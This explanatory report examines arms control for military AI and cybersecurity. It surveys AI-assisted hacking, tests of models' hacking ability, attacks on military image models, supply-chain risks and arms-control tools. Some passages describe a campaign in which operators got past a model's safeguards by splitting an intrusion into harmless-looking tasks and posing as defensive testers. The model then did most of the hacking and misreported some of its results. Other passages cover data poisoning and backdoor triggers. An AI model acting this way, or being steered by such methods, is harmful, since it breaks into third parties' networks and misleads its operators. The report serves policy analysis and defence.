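# Arms control where artificial intelligence meets cybersecurity in the military

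## What are the AI-ICT security nexus and arms control?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computer networks and to guard their own. Much of their other AI, such as software that analyses satellite pictures or plans supply convoys, also runs on networks, where an adversary can reach it. Researchers call this two-way relation the AI-ICT security nexus. ICT stands for information and communications technology, meaning computers, networks, software and the data they carry. UN diplomats say "ICT" where most people say "cyber". Arms control is the practice of states agreeing to limit the weapons they hold, sell or use.

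States discuss ICT, AI, autonomous weapons and space technology in different forums, and sometimes discuss one technology in several forums at once, as the law professor Rain Liivoja observed in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* in 2026. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, works across these subjects. Its paper *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* (2026) says that the nexus has no clear place in the framework of norms, law and cooperation that states have built for ICT. Whether arms control can help depends on what there is to limit.

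### Models, flaws and intrusions

States have no agreed definition of AI. In the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology* (2025), the Secretary-General instead describes it as systems that learn, solve problems, make predictions and carry out tasks that seem to require something like human intelligence.

Most current AI systems are built around a model, which gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, developers run large amounts of data through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it (its parameters) until its outputs are close enough to the right ones. A large model has billions of parameters, and engineers usually cannot tell from them why the model labelled a given picture "tank". Training and using a model both take processing power, or compute. An open-weight model is one whose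 parameters the developer has published for anyone to download and run. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, often over many steps.

All software contains mistakes, some of which are useful to an attacker. Persi Paoli and Dominioni (2024), in *Exploring the AI–ICT Security Nexus*, define a vulnerability as a flaw in an ICT system that a perpetrator can use, and an exploit as a program or piece of code that takes advantage of one. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a system or network. It may begin with an exploit or with phishing, a deceptive message that tricks an employee into handing over a password. Once inside, the attacker can run a payload, the part of the malicious software that steals, scrambles or destroys. Vendors use patches to repair the vulnerabilities they know of. If attackers find a vulnerability before the vendor does, an exploit for it is called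 a "zero-day".

Mraz (2026), in *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, defines a cyberattack as any deliberate act against the confidentiality, integrity or availability of ICT systems or data. In a military headquarters, an enemy could breach confidentiality by reading its maps, integrity by altering them, or availability by stopping them from loading. The definition covers criminals as well as states and is much wider than "attack" in the law of armed conflict. Governments still dispute what that legal term means for computer operations. Attribution is the process of working out who was behind an incident, first from the technical traces and then as a political judgement.

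### Three relations between AI and ICT

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the relations between AI and ICT security. A brigade headquarters receives 10,000 drone photographs a day, but its analysts have time for only a few hundred. An image model first marks the photographs that probably show vehicles or artillery and moves them to the top of the analysts' queue. A contractor trained the model on labelled pictures from earlier operations. The model runs partly on machines at the headquarters and partly in a commercial cloud, on computers the army rents from a provider and uses over a network.

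**AI as a tool.** An adversary can use AI to attack the headquarters' network. An AI agent might search the software that receives the photographs for a vulnerability, then write an exploit and try it, or it might draft a plausible message to the sergeant who looks after the server. The headquarters can defend itself with AI software that learns the normal pattern of traffic and raises an alarm when thousands of photographs start leaving the network. These tools don't depend on the image model, and would also work for attacking or defending a hospital or a bank. UNIDIR's researchers classify such uses by whether they occur outside a network's perimeter, on it or inside it.

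In a Lieber Institute article, Liivoja hypothesizes that AI will matter more in cyber operations than elsewhere in war, because they are digital from start to finish and avoid the problems of sensing and movement that complicate AI in tanks or aircraft. Liivoja has no doubt that AI has already made cyber activity faster and more autonomous.

**AI as a target.** *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) groups the usual attacks on AI systems by purpose: to degrade performance, to get at the data, or to get at the model. In the invented case, enemy soldiers might drape their trucks in netting with a pattern that the image model misclassifies as scrub, though a human analyst would still recognise a truck. They might slip mislabelled pictures into the contractor's training data, which is data poisoning. Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor,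 a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input, so that the model classifies any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof as a civilian van. The soldiers might also query the model repeatedly until they can build a copy, then test their camouflage on the copy.

The netting requires no intrusion. Every computer at the headquarters works as its makers intended and nobody has stolen a file, yet the photographs of trucks still sit at the bottom of the queue. The analysts may not suspect an enemy, since a system that performs well in a desert may do badly in snow, as Persi Paoli and colleagues point out. A run of missed vehicles could mean sabotage or just a change of weather. Data poisoning is closer to conventional hacking, because the easiest way to reach the contractor's training data may be to break into the contractor's network, in which case a weakness in ICT becomes a weakness in AI.

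A military AI model depends on chips, electricity and network connections, and the military owns only some of them. Cloud computing has a growing role in defence, according to the United Nations report, and it enlarges the "attack surface", meaning all the places where an attacker can try to get in. The customer and the cloud provider share responsibility for securing those places.

Cloud services also depend on buildings that can be attacked. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third site in Bahrain, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the resulting outages affected banking and payments. In October Ukrainian drones knocked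 out three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Connor Martin, who analysed both episodes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), argues that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and cannot move, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build. The Yandex sites housed supercomputers with American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily buy again.

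It is less clear how much an army would lose in such a strike. These reports mainly describe disruption to civilian life, and Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia was already years behind. Backups also made a large difference in the Gulf. Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, but by then most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. The invented headquarters could likewise keep sorting photographs, perhaps more slowly, if it had a second copy of the model on its own machines. Otherwise, a drone strike hundreds of kilometres away would force the analysts to go back to opening 10,000 pictures by hand.

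Mraz divides the subject a little differently, into AI-powered attacks, AI-powered defences and attacks on AI systems. NIST, the US standards agency, used nearly the same three headings in its December 2025 draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity. Neither gives physical dependence its own heading. It deserves one for arms control because a state can locate and count data centres and chips, which it mostly cannot do with code.

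### The military domain

For years, governments discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons, which can select and strike targets without further human action. The discussion has widened since 2023, according to the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the first UN resolution on AI in a military context. The Secretary-General then invited views with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to a UNIDIR briefing note for states.

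"The military domain" covers far more than weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues include command and control, where AI helps staff to plan missions and compare courses of action, as well as intelligence, uncrewed vehicles, offensive and defensive cyber operations, logistics, training, recruitment and finance. The back-office uses belong on the list because an army cannot mobilise without them, which also gives an adversary reason to attack them. The headquarters' image model falls under intelligence. A rule about weapons might well not cover it because it fires nothing, although a commander may choose targets to shell from the top of its queue.

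Nuclear forces are the most sensitive part of the domain. Debate about them has centred on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making. Persi Paoli and colleagues caution that any detailed account of AI's effect on NC3 is partly speculative because of the secrecy around these systems.

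The military domain has no clear boundary, because armies do different jobs in different countries. Some only fight wars, while others also guard borders, help the police against organised crime or deliver medical supplies after a flood. If the brigade in the example lent its drones and its image model to a flood rescue, some governments would call that a military use of AI and others would hesitate to. Persi Paoli and colleagues hold that this variety should not obstruct international governance and may even make the debate more inclusive. That seems right for a discussion forum but is harder to accept for a binding limit, because the parties need to know which systems they have promised to restrict.

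### What arms control does

Arms control consists of agreed limits on having, testing, deploying, transferring or using weapons. These limits may be set by a treaty or by a political promise without legal force. The most ambitious form of arms control is disarmament, the complete removal of a type of weapon, but most agreements are more limited. States that distrust each other still sign them because each prefers limits on both sides to limits on neither, and because unlimited competition is expensive and makes war more dangerous.

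A limit on use lets states keep their weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war, but it allowed its parties to keep making and storing both. In the nexus, such a limit would restrict what states may do with their own AI or to the AI of others. Mraz mentions calls for an international norm against cyberattacks on AI systems, particularly in fields such as transport and defence, where tampering could kill people. Under such a norm, the enemy in the example could keep all its hacking tools but would have to leave the contractor's training data alone.

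Limits on possession apply to the weapon itself, even if it is never used. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, so a state can break it in peacetime without harming anybody. Limits on transfer govern who else can get the weapon. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 lets states keep and buy conventional arms but forbids them to approve exports they know will be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Some parties already include drones in the reports they file under the treaty. A drone crosses borders as physical cargo with customs papers, but its buyer could download the image model that sorts its photographs.

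Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. It makes cheating harder and riskier but seldom proves that nobody cheats. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the best-known system. Governments declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit to check these declarations. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, but this did not rule out undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stocks it had listed, and the inspectors then spent years finding gaps in the list.

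Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps such as notifications, data exchanges and hotlines that make it less likely that one state misreads another. They don't limit what states may have or do. Under the UN Register of Conventional Arms, for example, governments report the major weapons they have imported and exported, and two of its categories expressly include uncrewed combat aircraft. A government that reports selling a hundred armed drones breaks no rule of the Register, but its neighbours learn of the sale. Persi Paoli and colleagues propose similar steps for military AI, including advance notice of certain exercises that involve AI and a channel for reporting accidents and near misses. The brigade could give such notice before testing its image model near a border, without showing anyone the model.

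## How does AI change attacks on computer networks and their defence?

In December 2024, Persi Paoli and Dominioni judged that AI helped attackers mostly before they entered a network, and helped defenders mostly at its edge and inside it. They based this on a simple model of an intrusion, built around the network's perimeter, meaning the systems that separate an organisation's network from the rest of the internet. Events since then have made part of their judgement outdated, as they expected when they called their brief a "living document".

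### The perimeter model

Suppose an adversary wants the drone photographs stored at the invented brigade headquarters. From outside the perimeter, without touching the network, it might find the server sergeant's social media profile, a job advertisement that mentions the headquarters' software, and a public database of known flaws in that software. The perimeter has a firewall that filters traffic, an email filter and a login system. The adversary has to get a message or an exploit past these and then keep its access. The staff's computers and the servers with the photographs are inside the perimeter, along with barriers that should stop an intruder from moving between parts of the network.

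Attackers gained most from AI outside the network perimeter, where the work had always taken a lot of manual effort and much of the material is public. At the perimeter, their use of AI was growing quickly, mainly because generative models could produce tailored emails and fake voices or video. Inside the network, Persi Paoli and Dominioni saw AI helping with only a few techniques, such as phishing messages sent from within the organisation, and human intruders still typed most commands.

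The two researchers thought malware that could run an intrusion by itself was some way off, for two reasons. A model needs data to learn from, and an attacker who hasn't yet entered a network has little data about it. The malware would also have to carry an entire AI model, and a firewall or detection system would probably notice a file that large. They added that smaller models might eventually solve the size problem.

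Defenders, by contrast, have the advantage of controlling the network and its records. The headquarters can train alarm software on months of its own login and file-transfer records. Without such software, analysts search the records by hand and often discover an intruder late. AI can also rank the alarms, suggest which machine to disconnect and draft the incident report.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

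Nine months after the UNIDIR brief, a state-backed group was using AI at every stage of its intrusions, including those inside the network. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company, which makes the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them.

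Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The operators' software split each intrusion into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm running a defensive test. People chose the targets and then mostly gave or withheld approval. Typically, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare to use it, and a person then reviewed the result for two to ten minutes before letting it continue. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Claude had the most freedom deep inside the victims' networks, where it searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value.

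Neither of the obstacles in the UNIDIR brief stopped this campaign. Claude ran on remote computers and directed ordinary hacking tools from there, so the group did not have to get a model past any firewall. The group also did not have to train a model on its victims' networks, because a general-purpose model can read what it finds in an unfamiliar network and work out what to try next, much as a human intruder would. Malware has also relied on a remote model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that used an online language model to write commands while it ran on the victim's machine. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28.

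An attacker who relies on a remote model can lose access to it. Anthropic noticed the sustained activity and closed the accounts, and a network's owner can block traffic to companies that offer AI models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the risk of having an account closed, but the model is somewhat less capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by four to five months on 70 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In early 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

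Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. In 2025, Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but models have improved considerably since.

### Government tests of hacking ability

AISI tracks the improvement by measuring models' time horizons. It gives models short hacking exercises and records how long each takes a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of them and experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of exercise, in human expert time, that it completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, or growing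 almost sixfold in a year. In November 2025, AISI's estimate of the doubling time had been eight months.

Two models released in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the longest exercises, so the test could no longer measure how good they were. Only six exercises take an expert eight hours or more, so the upper end of the scale is uncertain. However, AISI limited how much text a model could process per exercise, which lowered the scores.

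Short exercises leave out the planning that a real intrusion requires, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. But the range was an easy target, because AISI had planted a route through it and the model began with access to the network.

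AISI made its next major range, Zero Energy, much harder. It spent five months building a network for an imaginary research company, followed many standard defensive practices and did not plant a route for attackers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs without human help, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

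The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would go unnoticed. AISI still regards the result as a minimum, because a model that passed might also have passed a harder test.

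*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports more mixed results. The model succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in exercises on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it scored only 52 percent on evading detection, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed against fully hardened targets, despite its perfect record on Zero Energy. The most likely explanation is that the two testers meant different things by "hardened", and the head start on Zero Energy may have helped too. The evasion score seems more important for armed forces, because an intruder that can enter almost any network but gets caught half the time is of limited use for long-term spying. It may still be good enough for sabotage that takes only minutes.

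### The attack on HAWK

AI can also find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects networks. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or a software update and whether anyone has altered it. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute CWI designed HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

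In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that halved the key strength of HAWK, a cryptographic algorithm. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. Cutting 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The model also made an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster.

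Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither finding endangered any system in use. The HAWK finding helped defenders because the flaw was found before anyone relied on the scheme. But $100,000 is a trivial sum for an intelligence agency, and an agency that found such a flaw in a scheme already protecting software updates would have good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict access to some of their cryptographic findings.

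### Finding and repairing flaws

Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for flaws. In July 2025 Google said its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers. According to Google, attackers already knew about the flaw and were about to use it. Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender writes patches, and by October 2025 it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Human researchers reviewed each fix first.

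DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested both skills together in its AI Cyber Challenge. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair the flaws without human help. A system had to prove that a flaw was real by producing an input that triggered it, and its patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. The average task cost about $152, about as much as the median break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. DARPA had the teams publish their systems so that any software maintainer could use them. Attackers can download them too, though the patching functions are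 of little use to them.

A patch protects a system only after the people who run it install the patch. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many site owners feared that attackers using AI would strike before they could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

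Five days later, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) found no reports of the feared mass exploitation, although attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The defenders did well, but it took an emergency effort and some lost service. It helped that PHP has active developers and that websites can usually be updated within hours.

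Another approach is to prove that a certain kind of flaw cannot occur. In formal verification, an engineer specifies a property that a program should have, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and writes a mathematical proof that the program has it, which a computer checks. This used to take so much work that few programs were verified. The verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found.

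Such a proof remains valid when attackers get better models, which is a great advantage over searching for flaws one at a time. But it covers only the property that someone wrote down, under stated conditions. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a type of chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not protect against larger inputs or a stolen password. Even if the headquarters ran only verified software, it could still lose its photographs if the sergeant answered a phishing email.

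### Does attack or defence gain more?

Attackers are usually thought to have the advantage because they need only one way into a network, while the defender has to close them all. AI adds to this advantage by making attempts cheap. At $168 a run, a small group could try hundreds of networks and ignore the failures. Persi Paoli and Dominioni had already warned in 2024 that AI lowered the barrier for unskilled attackers. Defenders can't ignore their mistakes as easily, since a bad patch or a false alarm can shut down a working system.

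The odds shift toward the defender once an intruder is inside the network, because the intruder then has to avoid detection at every step. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried an independent 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm, an intruder would finish unnoticed only about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). Real steps are not independent, and an alarm matters only if somebody responds to it, but the calculation suggests why tests without defenders probably overstate the danger to a well-defended network. Defenders can also run the same models against their own network before attackers do, with access to the source code and no need to hide.

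Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more, with the search for software flaws as one example. In a simplified version, a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find a share *p* of them. The attacker can use the 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If only half of the defender's patches are installed in time, the attacker can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2) flaws.

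| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every patch is in place | Usable flaws if half are in place |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders patch quickly, better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first and the defender later, but if patching is slow, they help the attacker throughout. This model is crude. Two sides with similar AI systems would tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, but programmers add new flaws with every release. Many small organisations and volunteer maintainers may also lack the money or time to search for flaws.

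In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson (2022) calculated that automatic exploit-writing would help attackers more than automatic patch-writing would help defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either. In May 2017, for example, the WannaCry outbreak disrupted hospitals in the United Kingdom through a flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier.

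On this evidence, AI probably favours attackers for now, at least against organisations that patch slowly or don't watch their networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre seems to agree about the direction. It responded to the Zero Energy results with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Over a longer period, the advantage could well move to defenders whose software is thoroughly searched for flaws, partly proven correct and quickly updated. Estimates of how long that would take are mostly guesswork, because no public test has pitted a leading AI attacker against a well-staffed defence that uses equally good AI.

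### Military systems that are slow to patch

Armed forces can update their ordinary office software about as fast as a large company can, but patching weapons can take much longer. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites officials who said that one weapon programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complex. In another case, the military had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment.

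There are sensible reasons for the delay. A faulty update to a missile launcher could kill the crew or leave the launcher useless in battle, whereas a faulty update to a website causes an outage. Some equipment is at sea or in the field for months, and some runs on old software that its maker no longer supports. AI can cut the time needed to write a patch from weeks to an hour, but it does little about these problems, so a weapon could stay in the right-hand column of the table long after most websites have left it. AI could also speed up testing, but a commander would still have to trust the result and take the system out of service to install the patch.

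Separation from the internet gives weapons some protection that websites lack. An enemy usually cannot download a copy of a radar's control software to practise on, and a model trained largely on public code may do worse with an unfamiliar military system. Lack of data about the target could therefore be a serious obstacle here, although it was a weak one in the 2025 espionage campaign. GAO's findings show the risk of relying on this protection. In one test, two people playing the enemy gained initial access to a weapon system within an hour and full control within a day, without modern AI. Programme officials had believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

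## How can military AI systems be attacked?

Many attacks on AI systems do not depend on faulty code, so an army could install every software patch immediately and still be vulnerable to them. Liivoja writes in the Lieber Institute article that military AI systems, from decision-support software to sensors and weapons, have "novel vulnerabilities" that an enemy can exploit. Persi Paoli and colleagues advise armed forces to reassess the risks at every stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.

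The contractor for the invented brigade headquarters adapts an existing image model with labelled pictures and delivers the result as a file, which the headquarters runs partly in a rented cloud. An enemy can interfere at each of these points.

### Poisoned training data

A programmer can fix an ordinary software flaw by finding and changing the faulty lines of code, then checking that the problem has gone. This does not work for data poisoning, because its effect is spread over the model's parameters and the surrounding software works as designed. If the contractor learns of the poisoning, it has to identify the poisoned pictures and retrain the model without them, or hope that more training on good pictures removes the bad behaviour.

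A backdoor is especially hard to notice. If an image model misclassifies only vehicles with a certain mark on the roof, it will score well on a test of 5,000 ordinary photographs, because none of them shows the mark.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models learned from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, learned from half or double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set,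 which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

The poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. At that ratio of text to parameters, the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. If the attack's success had depended on this percentage, attacking the largest model would also have taken 0.0035 percent, which is 9.1 million tokens or about 5,400 documents. The table adds a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion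 tokens.

| Training text | Poisoned documents needed if the share matters | Poisoned documents needed if the number matters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 312,500 | 250 |

One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, but getting 312,500 pages into a training set would take an organisation, and somebody would be more likely to notice. If the number of pages needed stays the same for bigger models, developers cannot rely on the volume of clean text to dilute the poisoned pages.

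The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but added examples that trained it to comply when a request contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning is probably the more relevant case for the headquarters, since its contractor started from an existing model. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

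These experiments are some way from a military attack. The largest model was small by current standards, all the models handled text rather than pictures, and producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safeguards. The experiments did not test whether backdoors planted in the first round of training survive the later rounds that turn a raw model into a product. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

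An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers harder than producing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer to hold more poison. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model. A military contractor's private picture collection should be harder to reach than the public web, although fewer outsiders would be checking it for anything odd.

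No government appears to have publicly documented a poisoned military model in a war. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a victim might not notice a well-hidden backdoor and would have reasons to keep quiet about one it found.

### Suppliers and common base models

Attackers have other routes besides the contractor's own pictures. The US National Security Agency's guidance on AI supply chains, summarised in Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services as possible sources of risk. Of these, dependence on outside models is the newest. Most buyers start from a base model trained by someone else, and many start from the same one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports more than 100,000 models derived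 from Qwen, a family of open-weight models by the Chinese company Alibaba.

The developer of a base model chooses its training data, so it could plant a hidden behaviour directly. That behaviour could then pass into thousands of products built on the model. Flaws in shared software libraries can spread in a similar way, but engineers can search for the faulty version and replace it with a corrected file. A base model is harder to replace, because the owner of an adapted model may not know which base it came from, and changing the base means repeating the adaptation and the testing.

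Some suppliers also work for both sides of a rivalry. The Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. American companies use Alibaba's models for customer support.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, investigated this dependence for seven months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the resulting report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. It compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment. Another House committee had warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later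 had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

The chairmen also found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their 12 recommendations. These include an "AI bill of materials" (a list of what an AI product contains), a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and funding for an American open-weight alternative.

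Some of the committees' own evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. Airbnb runs its adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash estimated that replacing a Chinese model could take six months, but the estimate was for a single model embedded in a larger system. A company that holds a copy of a model can also keep running it if the developer goes bankrupt or turns hostile, whereas a phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier.

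In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the investigation politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and has an interest in the matter, as do the American AI developers the committees consulted, because they sell competing models.

Future access to open-weight models is uncertain. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* describes signals that the United States might restrict them by blacklisting Chinese companies and that China might do so through export controls. Users would keep their current versions but gradually fall behind.

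The chairmen's case is much stronger for the headquarters' image model than for a chatbot that rebooks holidays, where it seems overstated. A rival state would have a clear motive to plant a trigger in a model that finds the rival's own trucks, and the army could not rule out a trigger by testing. An army could reasonably refuse a rival's base model for such work without proof of a backdoor. Other governments could refuse American models for the same reason.

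### Stolen and copied models

A trained model is a file, and one with 13 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A thief would probably get it through an ordinary intrusion or with an employee's help. The owner could then patch the flaw or dismiss the employee, but the thief would still have the model. The owner could only respond to that by training a different model, and even that may not help much, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

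An enemy with the headquarters' file could test camouflage without first building a copy of the model from repeated queries. An AI developer whose model file was taken would lose the commercial and military advantage of having a model that nobody else can run. In March 2023, someone posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had begun offering them to approved researchers, and Meta could not get them back. There seems to be no comparable public case involving a military model.

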